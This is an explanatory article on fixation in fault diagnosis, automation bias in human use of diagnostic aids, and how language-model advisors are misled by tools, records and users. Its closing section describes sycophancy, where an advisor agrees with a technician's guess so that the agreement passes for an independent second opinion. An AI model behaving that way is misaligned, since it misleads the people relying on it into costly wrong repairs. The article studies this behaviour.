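In a study published in 1984, David Woods examined 99 simulated emergencies handled by 23 experienced nuclear power plant crews. The crews caught about half of the mistakes they made in carrying out intended actions, but none of the mistakes they made in identifying the state of the plant. Someone new to the situation had to point those out.

One explanation is that the two kinds of mistake give the operator different evidence of the error. An operator who meant to open valve 3 but opened valve 4 can compare the result with the intention. But when an operator misunderstands the state of the plant, the action looks right because it fits that misunderstanding, and odd readings may look like further effects of the fault already identified.

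In 1990 De Keyser and Woods described three patterns of fixation. In "this and nothing else", people stay with one explanation and repeat the same actions or checks. In "everything but that", they jump from one explanation to another without considering the right one. In "everything is OK", they don't react to evidence of a problem. The second pattern is an awkward fit with keeping to a first diagnosis, because people keep changing their diagnosis and only the exclusion of one possibility stays fixed. If they rejected that possibility early on, they need a reason to reconsider it, but if it never occurred to them, the problem is that their list of candidates is too short.

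### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor.

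The valve had an indicator light in the control room, which the plant's owner had added after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. The light would have looked the same with the valve stuck open, so it was no evidence against the fault that had occurred.

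Another instrument reinforced the operators' misdiagnosis. It showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure. The reactor was losing water, but steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing that level up. The operators had learned to read a rising level as a sign that the whole system had plenty of water, and their training had stressed the danger of letting the tank fill completely. A few minutes into the accident, they therefore cut back the emergency cooling water that had started automatically.

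Signs of the leak included a hot drain pipe downstream of the valve, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump (the pit that collects leaked water) and falling coolant pressure, according to the technology news site BTW Media. The hot pipe was the main symptom, but the operators had another explanation for it. The relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the pipe usually ran hot.

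The leak continued for about two hours and twenty-two minutes, until the operators closed a second valve, the block valve, in the same line. One of them later gave two accounts of why they closed it. In one, a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, and in the other, the crew could think of nothing else to try. The first account would fit Woods's finding about fresh eyes. Closing the valve stopped the leak, but the operators still didn't realise how much water the reactor had lost, and they restored stable cooling only that evening. By then much of the reactor core had melted.

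Other investigations blamed "operator error". The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but it didn't accept operator error as the fundamental cause. The emergency procedure for a stuck-open relief valve didn't mention that coolant would keep escaping until somebody closed the block valve. Fixation alone doesn't explain the accident, because the crew also had a misleading light, a misleading level reading and incomplete instructions.

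### When the contrary reading is wrong

People who ignore a contrary reading are sometimes right, because sensors fail too. Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious accidents at nuclear facilities and found that in those at reactors, the operator typically didn't trust data indicating rare but risky states. This distrust has a rational basis, because if a dangerous state is much rarer than a bad sensor, most readings that indicate it are false.

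Suppose an operator is 99% sure that a valve is closed. A temperature sensor then gives a high reading, which it would give 90% of the time with the valve open and 5% of the time with the valve closed. The probability that the valve is closed falls only to about 85%, so keeping the diagnosis is reasonable. An operator who started at 90% should drop to 33% on the same reading. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates agrees with the first, even the operator who started at 99% should drop to about 23%. Reading the first sensor again would add very little, because any fault that caused the first reading would still be there.

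People can easily misdiagnose a fault by explaining away each reading separately. At Three Mile Island, a leaky valve explained the hot pipe well enough, but it didn't explain the falling pressure. Each explanation may be plausible, but the diagnosis is correct only if all of them are true at once.

Before the true fault is known, the best sign of whether an operator is fixated or justifiably confident is probably what they do about a reading they reject. A justified operator treats "the sensor is bad" as a diagnosis that needs checking, and can name a result that would change their mind. Strength of belief doesn't distinguish the two, because a fixated operator and a well-informed one may both be 99% sure. An experimenter who planted the fault can easily call a crew fixated, but the crew doesn't yet know the outcome.

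Rasmussen gives the example of the astronomer Lalande, who was mapping the stars in 1795 when he noticed that one of them had moved between two nights. He crossed out the first observation, put a question mark beside the second and carried on. He had seen Neptune, half a century before anyone discovered it. An observing error was more likely than a new planet, so his judgement was reasonable. But he gave so little weight to what it would mean if the observation were correct that he didn't repeat it.

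Nobody can check every odd reading, least of all with a hundred alarms sounding. A crew that dropped its diagnosis at each one would jump between explanations without testing any of them properly. How much checking a reading deserves depends on how much time and effort the check takes and on what happens if the reading is true. Sometimes an operator can act without knowing whether it is true. At Three Mile Island, closing the block valve would have added little risk, since the reactor had other safety valves. Even an operator who was 85% sure that the relief valve was closed had good reason to close the block valve.

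### Matching the help to the failure

Each failure calls for different help, and a single confident answer could make each of them worse. Nobody in these studies had an AI advisor, so the last column is inferred from how people reason unaided. If people also tended to defer to automated advice, that would add to these effects.

| Failure | Help that fits | What one confident answer could do |
|---|---|---|
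| Fixation | Point out a symptom the diagnosis leaves unexplained, and suggest an independent check | If it agrees with the diagnosis, give the person another reason to dismiss contrary readings |
| Too few candidate causes | Add causes, and make clear that the list is incomplete | End the search for other causes |
| Poor choice of data | Suggest a safe, affordable test whose result would differ between the remaining causes | Lead the person to collect readings that fit the answer but fit its rivals equally well |
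| Weak counterfactual reasoning | Give the frequency of the finding in machines without the symptom | Make any defect in the named part look like proof |

Help can be useless if it addresses the wrong problem. A longer list of possible causes does little for a crew that has already considered and rejected the true one, and a list of twenty causes with no suggested test may only lead to more filtering. Pointing out an unexplained symptom won't help much if the person can't think of anything that would explain it.

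In 1974, Goodstein and colleagues described a related difficulty, which is that operators tend to consider the likeliest explanation first, whereas safety may require them to look at a rarer and more dangerous one. They proposed helping operators test the likeliest explanation quickly, rather than forcing the dangerous one on them, while guarding against the habit of seeing "only what one wishes to see". They didn't test the proposal. It is appealing because the operator would lose little time if the likeliest explanation were right, and would otherwise get early evidence against it.

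Some evidence also supports having one party propose a diagnosis and another examine it, as in critiquing, where the advisor comments on the person's own diagnosis. In the experiments in *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently tried to disprove a hypothesis when they only had to assess it, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with it. These were undergraduates looking for rules behind number sequences, a very different task from diagnosing a machine fault. Still, a technician may well examine the advisor's diagnosis more critically than their own if the advisor presents it as something to test.

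## When people follow wrong advice or reject good advice

A technician who tests the advisor's diagnosis will catch many of its mistakes, but people often skip the test. In a series of experiments in Berlin, engineering students worked with a computer aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. The aid was nearly always right. When it finally named the wrong fault, many students acted on its diagnosis, even though a few mouse clicks would have disproved it. People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring an aid that diagnoses better than they do.

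### The terms, applied to one machine

Suppose an advisor monitors the overheating machine's sensors and suggests causes. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and it can lead to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, such as when a technician replaces a working pump because the advisor identified it as the cause. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the advisor did not report it. For example, the machine runs hotter all morning, but nobody looks at the gauge because the advisor gives no warning. *Under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice, such as when the advisor correctly identifies the filter as the cause but the technician replaces the pump anyway.

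Two more terms describe how people come to make these errors. *Complacency* is monitoring or checking an automated system too little. *Automation bias* is relying on the system's advice, or its silence, instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. A technician who never checks the advisor's diagnoses is complacent, but makes a commission error only when the advisor is wrong.

A commission error isn't always a sign of automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reserves the term for cases where the person could have found evidence against the advice. The bias is weak if the person doesn't consult that evidence, and strong if the person knows about it and follows the advice anyway. By this definition, a technician who replaced the pump because the advisor said to, and had no way to test it, made a mistake but wasn't biased.

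### A diagnostic aid for a spacecraft cabin

The Berlin experiments used AutoCAMS, a simulation of the equipment that keeps the air in a spacecraft cabin breathable. Its five subsystems control quantities such as oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure and temperature. The subsystems run automatically until a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails. The operator must then identify the fault, send the right repair order, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair, while also attending to two smaller tasks: noting the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appears.

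An aid called AFIRA raises an alarm, names the fault and lists what to do about it. People can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the last few minutes. The simulation hides each reading until the person clicks on it, and hides it again after ten seconds, so the log records which readings the person called up before sending the repair order. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings would confirm or disprove each diagnosis, and scored checking as the share of those readings that the person looked at.

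*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded for not following the procedure. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. In training, about half also saw it miss two of ten faults. The main session had 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid handled 11 correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

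On that last fault, 74% of the students sent the wrong repair order. About a fifth of these students had called up every reading they needed to disprove the diagnosis, and the rest had skipped at least some. The students who accepted the false diagnosis had already checked less on the first nine faults, when the aid was right. They looked at 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% for the students who caught the false diagnosis.

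Seeing the aid miss faults in training helped students only with missed faults. The first time the aid stayed silent in the main session, 18% of the students with that experience overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others. On the second missed fault, 22% of the others overlooked it. Commission errors were about equally common in both groups. The students with that experience seem to have learned to distrust the alarm without learning anything about the diagnoses, which is reasonable because an alarm and a diagnosis can fail for different reasons. But it means, as Bahner and colleagues conclude, that training should include failures of every function the aid has.

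The 74% figure is limited evidence about technicians. Each student received only one false diagnosis, so the figure comes from 23 yes-or-no results for one fault. The students had never used the simulation before the study, and mistakes in it harmed nobody.

### Degrees of automation

An aid may only name the fault, or it may also recommend what to do, or even carry out the recommendation. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared these three *degrees of automation* with working unaided. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. Everyone worked without an aid in the first of five 40-minute blocks. Three groups then had an aid for three blocks and worked without it in the last. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it gave a false diagnosis at the end of the fourth block.

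| | No aid | Names the fault | Also lists actions | Also carries them out once confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | Longer | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time with oxygen out of range | Longer | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Wrong on the fault that the aid misdiagnosed | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

The aids helped when their diagnoses were right. The students initially diagnosed between 81% and 87% of the faults correctly. Those with an aid then got nearly all of them right, while the unaided group improved only to about 91%. But the unaided students did far better on the one fault that the aid misdiagnosed. Thirteen of the 14 found the true cause, so the fault wasn't too hard for people with this training.

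All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but students with the most automated one accepted them faster. Confirming the most complex faults required checking two readings and then intervening in the system to see how it reacted. Most students in that group checked the readings but tended to skip the intervention. Workshop checks often resemble the intervention, because the technician has to do something to the machine.

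The differences in commission errors between the three aids could easily be due to chance, and Manzey and colleagues conclude that these errors didn't depend on the degree of automation. But with groups of 14, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

In the last block, the students worked without the aid. None of the groups had become worse at diagnosis, and they identified faults faster than in the first block. The two groups that had kept controlling the system by hand improved considerably at it, but the group whose aid had done this for them had lost practice and got slightly worse.

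This suggests that an advisor that only names faults puts diagnostic skill at risk but not manual skill. The students may have kept their diagnostic skill because they kept checking more than 90% of the necessary readings, which is practice at diagnosis. Technicians who stop checking would lose that practice, and they would have months or years to get rusty. Manzey and colleagues think their experiment may underestimate the loss because it lasted only hours.

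Losing a skill matters more when the tool replacing it is less reliable. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that few people worry about calculators making them slower at mental arithmetic, because calculators are highly reliable and the skill is narrow. Diagnosis is a broader skill, and someone still needs it when the advisor fails.

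More automation doesn't always mean less checking. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others, on essentially the same task, in which an aid acted by itself unless the person vetoed it within a fixed time. People with this aid spent longer cross-checking than people with a less automated one, and coped better when the aid broke down completely. They may have checked for longer because the aid waited in any case, so they gained nothing by agreeing quickly. The conditions also differed in time pressure and practice, so the result is only suggestive.

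### Three routes to a commission error

Of the 18 students who acted on the false diagnosis in the 2012 experiment, only seven had not called up all the necessary readings. The other 11 had called them all up and still sent the wrong repair order. They might have noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and decided to trust the aid, or they might have looked at the numbers without taking them in.

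Students who accepted the false diagnosis seem to have done so through inattention. They spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students, who used the most automated aid. The aid's final diagnosis was false. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked the student what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and they had come to do so in three different ways.

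- **Not checking.** Six hadn't looked at all the necessary readings.
- **Looking without seeing.** Four had looked at all of them but couldn't say correctly what they had seen. Three of these reported a normal nitrogen flow, as the false diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower.
- **Discounting.** One had seen the contradictory readings, could report them, and followed the aid anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

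By contrast, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling the readings. Some of the students who seemed not to have seen a reading may have seen it and then reconstructed it from the diagnosis when asked. In either case, the diagnosis had replaced the reading in their minds.

The routes need different remedies. A reminder to check could help the six who hadn't checked. The four who looked at the reading without taking it in had already checked, so they needed something that made them compare it with what the diagnosis implied.

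The second experiment also varied the students' experience before the final diagnosis. Some had seen the aid diagnose five faults correctly and others 20, and half of each group had received a false diagnosis at the start.

| Commission errors | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First false diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Second false diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

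One early failure cut the error rate from about 20% to 5%. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to make people more careless. Twenty correct diagnoses in two hours may be too few to have that effect, since a technician could see hundreds in a year.

The Berlin laboratory also tested the effect of tiredness. Thirty-two students did the task once in the daytime and once in the early morning after more than 20 hours awake. Half received the false diagnosis by day and half at night. Seven of the 16 who received it by day acted on it, but only one of the 16 who received it at night did. At night, the students checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% by day, and took about three seconds longer before sending a repair order. They seem to have known that they were impaired and compensated for it. But they also found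 the work more effortful and were slower to click on the icon, and those who had used the most automated aid had more trouble when they had to work without it. Compensating is also much easier for a single night in an experiment, with an alarm to announce each fault, than during a month of night shifts.

### Why the rate varies so much

Manzey and colleagues report that between 21% and 75% of people made the commission error in earlier AutoCAMS studies. The lower figure represents five of 24 people, which is compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 42%. The upper figure is the 74% from Bahner and colleagues, or 17 of 23 students, which is compatible with a true rate between about 52% and 90%. The samples were small, but these ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

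The difference is probably partly because some students in the study with the low rate had seen the aid fail in training, while no student in the study by Bahner and colleagues had seen it give a wrong diagnosis. But this can't be the whole explanation, because students who had never seen a wrong diagnosis made the error in 20% of cases in one of the 2012 experiments and 43% in the other.

How thoroughly the students checked also fits the pattern. Those in Bahner and colleagues' study looked at 60% of the relevant readings on average, and those in the 2012 experiments looked at more than 90% of the necessary ones. The comparison is rough, because a reading can be relevant without being necessary, and it doesn't explain why one group checked less than the other.

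Better training may not be enough to prevent this error. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the second 2012 experiment, reports that students had to pass a 45-minute practical test before taking part. That might be why only 20% of those new to false diagnoses made the error. However, students in the sleep experiment passed a similar test, and seven of 16 still made the error during the day.

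The false diagnoses may also have differed in how easily a person could disprove them. Nobody seems to have varied all these factors in a single experiment, so we can't tell from the range which matters most. Because the percentages vary, none of them can be used as the general rate at which people follow wrong advice.

### Pilots and simulated cockpits

Experienced professionals make commission errors as well. In a 1992 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, pilots dealt with an engine fire in a simulator. An automated checklist gave the wrong instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of pilots did so despite contradictory instrument readings, according to Jovchevski and colleagues. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the automated checklist seems to have tripled the error rate.

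Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder studied pilots whose aircraft was collecting ice. The right response depends on whether the ice is on the wings or the tailplane. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, both aids increased the number of correct responses when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the advice. The harm was greater with the aid that also recommended an action.

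This seems to conflict with the AutoCAMS finding that the degree of automation made no difference to commission errors, but the two comparisons were different. All three AutoCAMS aids named a specific fault, which left only one sensible repair order. Pilots who heard only the ice's location still had to work out the response, which gave them another chance to notice that something was wrong. An advisor's wording may therefore matter most when it turns a finding into an instruction, as in "replace the pump" rather than "the flow is low".

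*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on work with Mosier, describes simpler tasks for undergraduates. In the first study, 80 students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events. Half had an aid that announced the events, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

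The students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, so overestimating the aid can't explain why they followed its wrong instructions.

In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs made as many errors as people working alone, and adding the word "verify" to each instruction had no effect. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but left omission errors unchanged. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. But the AutoCAMS results show that training can reduce it, at least when people experience a wrong diagnosis rather than just hear that one is possible.

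Skitka also gave students written scenarios in which a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and stated how reliable each was. In one, a car's computer warned that the engine was overheating for lack of oil pressure while the gauges looked normal, or the other way round. When shown both sources, the students had no general preference for the computer. They tended to follow the more reliable source, but when stopping the car was safe, they also leaned towards whichever source called for action. Although these choices were hypothetical, they fit the finding that only one of the 11 students in Berlin knowingly discounted the readings. People seem to follow wrong advice mainly because they don't attend to the contrary evidence, and less often because they weigh it and prefer the computer.

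### Giving up on a good aid

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Researchers have studied misuse of diagnostic aids much more closely, perhaps because it is easier to test: an experimenter can plant one wrong diagnosis and count how many people follow it.

The best-documented reason people give up on an aid is that they have seen it make a mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues describe *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen a program err avoid or overrule it even though it demonstrably outperforms them. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may also reject an aid because they overestimate their own ability, cannot see how the system works, or were already uncomfortable with automation. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, cited by Manzey and colleagues, found that operators trust an aid less when it fails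 at tasks they find easy. A technician who sees an advisor get a part number wrong might therefore ignore it on a difficult diagnosis, where it could be much more useful.

Trust in an aid falls faster than it recovers. In the second 2012 experiment, students rated their trust in the aid before each block. A single false diagnosis at the start sharply lowered their trust, and it took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it. Even then, the ratings of students who had seen the failure never reached those of students who hadn't.

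But people can trust an aid less without under-relying on it. The students who trusted the aid less looked at more of the necessary readings (97% compared with 92%), didn't take significantly longer, and were better at catching the next false diagnosis. They had no reason to abandon the aid, because they could check it in seconds. A technician who needs an hour to check a diagnosis may, after one bad experience, find it easier to stop asking the advisor than to check everything it suggests.

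Skitka's first study lets us estimate how much accuracy people would lose by giving up an imperfect aid. The table shows the average number of correct responses. For unaided students on the six events with wrong instructions, the figure is calculated by subtracting their other scores from their total.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
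| 6 that it missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Without the aid, people would make about six fewer errors on the events it got wrong and 11 more on the events it got right. Someone who noticed only the aid's failures would miss the 11 errors it prevented. The same is likely in a workshop, where a good pump in the scrap bin is visible evidence of bad advice, but a technician who ignores good advice and finds the fault two hours later may never learn that the advisor was right.

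### Should people just follow an advisor that is usually right?

Checking an advisor's diagnoses can improve accuracy even when the advisor is right more often than the technician, although checking takes time and someone who overrules a better diagnostician will usually be wrong. In the first 2012 experiment, the aid was right about 18 of 19 faults, or 95%, while unaided students were right about 91% of the time. A student who accepted every diagnosis unchecked would therefore have done better than the unaided students. The students who actually had the aid did better still, at about 98%, because 24 of the 42 caught its one mistake.

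The argument assumes that the advisor is as accurate on the machine in front of the technician as it is overall. That assumption fails when the advisor's errors cluster in rare faults and the technician can see some sign that the case is unusual.

Suppose the advisor has diagnosed a faulty pump in 100 overheating machines and was right about 96 of them. As before, a flow test costs 100 euros and a new pump 2,000 euros. Ten of the machines had something odd, such as a pump only a month old, and three of the four wrong diagnoses were among those ten.

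| Policy | Cost of tests | Cost of good pumps replaced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the advisor | 0 | 8,000 euros | 8,000 euros |
| Always test first | 10,000 euros | 0 | 10,000 euros |
| Test only the ten odd machines | 1,000 euros | 2,000 euros | 3,000 euros |

If the only options are to follow the advisor every time or test every time, the simple argument is right, because following the advisor is cheaper. But the advisor was right about 89 of the 90 ordinary machines and only seven of the ten odd ones, so a technician who can tell the two kinds apart can do much better than either policy. The calculation also assumes that a misdiagnosis costs no more than an unnecessary pump. If the real fault could wreck the machine in the meantime, and errors cost more than 2,500 euros on average, testing every pump would be cheaper than always following the advisor.

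The argument for following the advice holds in some situations. If nothing visible distinguishes the advisor's likely errors from its successes, the technician can't choose which cases to check, and checking them all may take more time than it saves. Checking also helps only if the technician has a test or a judgement that is better than the advisor's in the suspicious cases. The Berlin researchers staged a fault that nearly all trained students could diagnose unaided, but real rare faults may be harder for technicians too, since they have seen so few of them. If the recommended repair is a cheap filter that takes two minutes to fit, fitting it may be the best test available.

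Selective testing works only if the technician is still paying attention. The policy that costs 3,000 euros depends on someone noticing the new pump, and a technician who has accepted dozens of correct diagnoses may see the pump without realizing that it matters.

### Advice from language models

Very few experiments seem to have tested how technicians or operators respond to right and wrong diagnoses from a language model, even in 2025 and 2026. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) concerns industrial fault diagnosis, but it deals with language models placed above diagnostic tools, where the advisor itself can be misled.

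The closest study of people is *Who's the Leader?* (2025), in which novices used ChatGPT to debug machine-learning code. The researchers recorded whether each person relied on the model, whether that was the right decision, and whether the person led the model or was led by it. One participant who led had already thought of possible causes and asked a specific question about settings, while one who was led was unsure how to start and asked, "What is wrong with this code?" Debugging is only an analogy for repair, because a programmer can usually undo a bad change and rerun the code without buying a part or stopping a production line.

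The distinction is still useful because the AutoCAMS students always received the aid's diagnosis first, whereas a technician who uses a chat assistant can begin with their own hypothesis. The technician may then be less inclined to accept a wrong diagnosis, or may ask only questions that fit the hypothesis.

AFIRA named one fault, which was either right or wrong, whereas a language model's answer can be partly correct, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. A technician might check the first three statements in an answer, find them all true, and accept the fourth without checking it.

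## How the advisor itself is misled by tools, records and users

A language-model advisor gets nearly all its information about a particular machine from specialist models, sensor summaries, manuals, old work orders and the technician. Any of these sources can be wrong, so the advisor can make the same two errors as the students in Berlin, by following a wrong source or rejecting a right one.

### A language model on top of a specialist

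Donghwan Kim's *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (October 2026) measured both errors. Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, diagnosed faults from written summaries of machine data. Each model answered each case three times, first with only the evidence, then with the same prompt again, and finally with a diagnosis from an outside source added to the prompt. Because a language model can change its answer by chance, only changes beyond those in the repeat call count as an effect of the advice.

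Kim used five datasets: three of bearing vibration, one from a simulated chemical plant, and one from a machine that etches metal on semiconductor wafers. In all five, wrong advice overturned some correct answers. On the etching data, it overturned six of 23 correct answers, while the repeat call overturned none.

The chemical plant was the main test because Kim fixed the procedure before running it. The test had 150 runs, covering normal operation and five faults, and the advice came from a real specialist model with its own natural mistakes. On average, the language models were right 64.7% of the time alone and 77.4% of the time with the specialist's diagnosis. The specialist alone was right 83.3% of the time, so adding a language model made the diagnoses less accurate. Always picking whichever source was right would have given 92.8%.

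The table sorts all 1,050 cases (seven models times 150 runs) by which source was right on its own. Some of the numbers follow from Kim's by subtraction.

| Right on its own | Cases | Combined answer right | Combined answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Only the specialist | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the language model | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |

The 140 cases are *missed corrections*, in which the specialist was right and the language model stayed wrong. The 15 are *adopted errors*, in which the language model dropped a right answer after seeing the specialist's wrong one. A designer who guarded only against adopted errors would therefore miss most of these failures. When only one source was right, it was the specialist 75% of the time, yet the combined answer was right in only 61% of these cases.

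Neither model was good at telling right advice from wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of the specialist's 58 corrections but kept only three of its 12 right answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its right answers but accepted none of 15 corrections. Both policies still made some sense. Judging from the counts, Sonnet alone was right only 53% of the time, so deferring helped it. Opus alone was exactly as accurate as the specialist, so always deferring would not have helped it.

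### What better evidence and more reasoning changed

Instructions mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other. When Kim told the models to weigh the two sources and not defer automatically, adopted errors fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161. When the prompt also included the model's own earlier diagnosis, adopted errors fell to zero, missed corrections rose to 215 and accuracy fell to 72.2%. This looks like fixation, although the earlier diagnosis's position, always just before the final instruction, may have mattered.

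Giving the models better evidence helped more. Kim compared two descriptions of the same recordings from one set of bearings. The generic description gave little more than how the vibration energy was spread across frequencies, while the fuller one added what to expect from each fault. In one case, damage to the outer ring should have produced vibration at 107.3 Hz, and the recording had a peak at 108.4 Hz. With the fuller description, wrong advice overturned fewer right answers in six of the seven models, and the average reduction was about 25 percentage points. Regrouping the chemical plant's readings by subsystem, without adding information, had no such benefit. Linking readings to faults probably matters more than arranging them neatly, though the two tests used different equipment.

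More reasoning effort made four of the models 5.2 percentage points more accurate on the chemical plant when they worked alone. Their combined answers improved by only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. On the bearings, more effort made no reliable difference to how easily wrong advice misled the models.

The study included no technicians, so it didn't measure what people would have done with these answers. The plant was a simulation, and the models chose from a short list of faults. Kim deliberately used a specialist that made enough mistakes to study, so combining sources may help less elsewhere. The prompt described the specialist's diagnosis as not itself physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it. On two of the bearing datasets, there was no clear difference between the combined answer and the better source in 18 of 22 comparisons. The combined answer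 was worse in three and better in one. A maker therefore can't assume that a language model will improve on a good specialist, and has to compare the two.

### What old work orders leave out

Work orders often mislead by omission. *Plant Memory* (2026) describes a month of them from a rice processing plant. One elevator had three orders, for a bearing change, a sprocket change and "general maintenance", and nothing linked them as one recurring problem. The orders recorded costs and materials but mostly omitted the symptom, the cause and what the technician did. An advisor that searched them could find the bearing change but no sign that the trouble had continued.

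It also matters when a record was written. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, studied 5,792 repairs to a type of cockpit display, each with a customer's report, a technician's report and a note of the repair. In their invented example, the customer writes that the display blanks intermittently in flight, and the technician later writes that the fault is in the processor assembly. They trained programs to predict from one of these texts which assembly the workshop had replaced. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was 0.46 higher with the technician's report than with the customer's, a much larger difference than the choice of program made.

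The advisor does better with the technician's report than with the customer's because the technician's already contains a diagnosis. Someone asking an advisor for help usually has only the equivalent of the customer's report, so a maker who tests the advisor on completed work orders will overestimate how well it performs. These records also treat the part that the workshop replaced as the correct answer, though that part may have been working.

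An advisor can also add to the bad records. John Deere's assistant, for example, lets users add an AI-generated resolution to a service ticket. If nobody notes whether the repair worked, an advisor that searches such tickets could later retrieve its own guess as a past case.

### The technician as a sensor

The advisor learns much of what happens at the machine only from the technician, who may leave things out, misread a gauge, or report a conclusion instead of a reading. *FaulT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that troubleshoot computer networks, includes three kinds of misleading report. The user may describe a fault that doesn't exist, blame the wrong device, or point to roughly the right place but give the wrong cause.

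The best evidence of how much information can get lost comes from medicine, so it is only an analogy for fault diagnosis. In an Oxford trial, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. According to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the whole scenario directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than people without them did.

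Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. During the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, so people had probably not told them everything that mattered. Many people also left the right suggestion out of their final answer. Bean and colleagues examined 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later.

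These figures don't carry over directly to a workshop. The trial ran from August to October 2024 with models that are now old, and a technician knows far more about pumps than most people know about medicine. A technician can also take another reading. But a technician's first message can easily leave out details too, especially ones that didn't seem important.

An advisor can ask for missing information. Another medical study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of a symptom-checking assistant. All four versions designed to draw out more symptoms were more accurate than the one that let the user lead. The assistant used Gemini 2.0 Flash, also an older model.

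Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, found a similar benefit with machines. They took 100 electrical, hydraulic and mechanical problems from online forums and scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100 by how close it came to the solution reported there. A language model that answered at once averaged 67.3. One that could first ask up to five questions averaged 72.3, and a more elaborate system that also tracked and challenged rival causes averaged 79.2. In their example of a water pump that sometimes fails to start, the user may already know whether the motor hums or is silent, and the answer helps to show whether it is receiving power.

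The user in these conversations was another language model, which answered from the forum thread. This is a serious weakness. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Questions probably help technicians too, but these scores don't show by how much.

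### When one guess looks like two opinions

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with its user. Suppose a half-sure technician types, "I think the pump's gone." The advisor agrees and adds some reasons, so the technician orders a new pump. The advisor may have agreed only because the technician suggested the pump, even though its answer looks like an independent second opinion.

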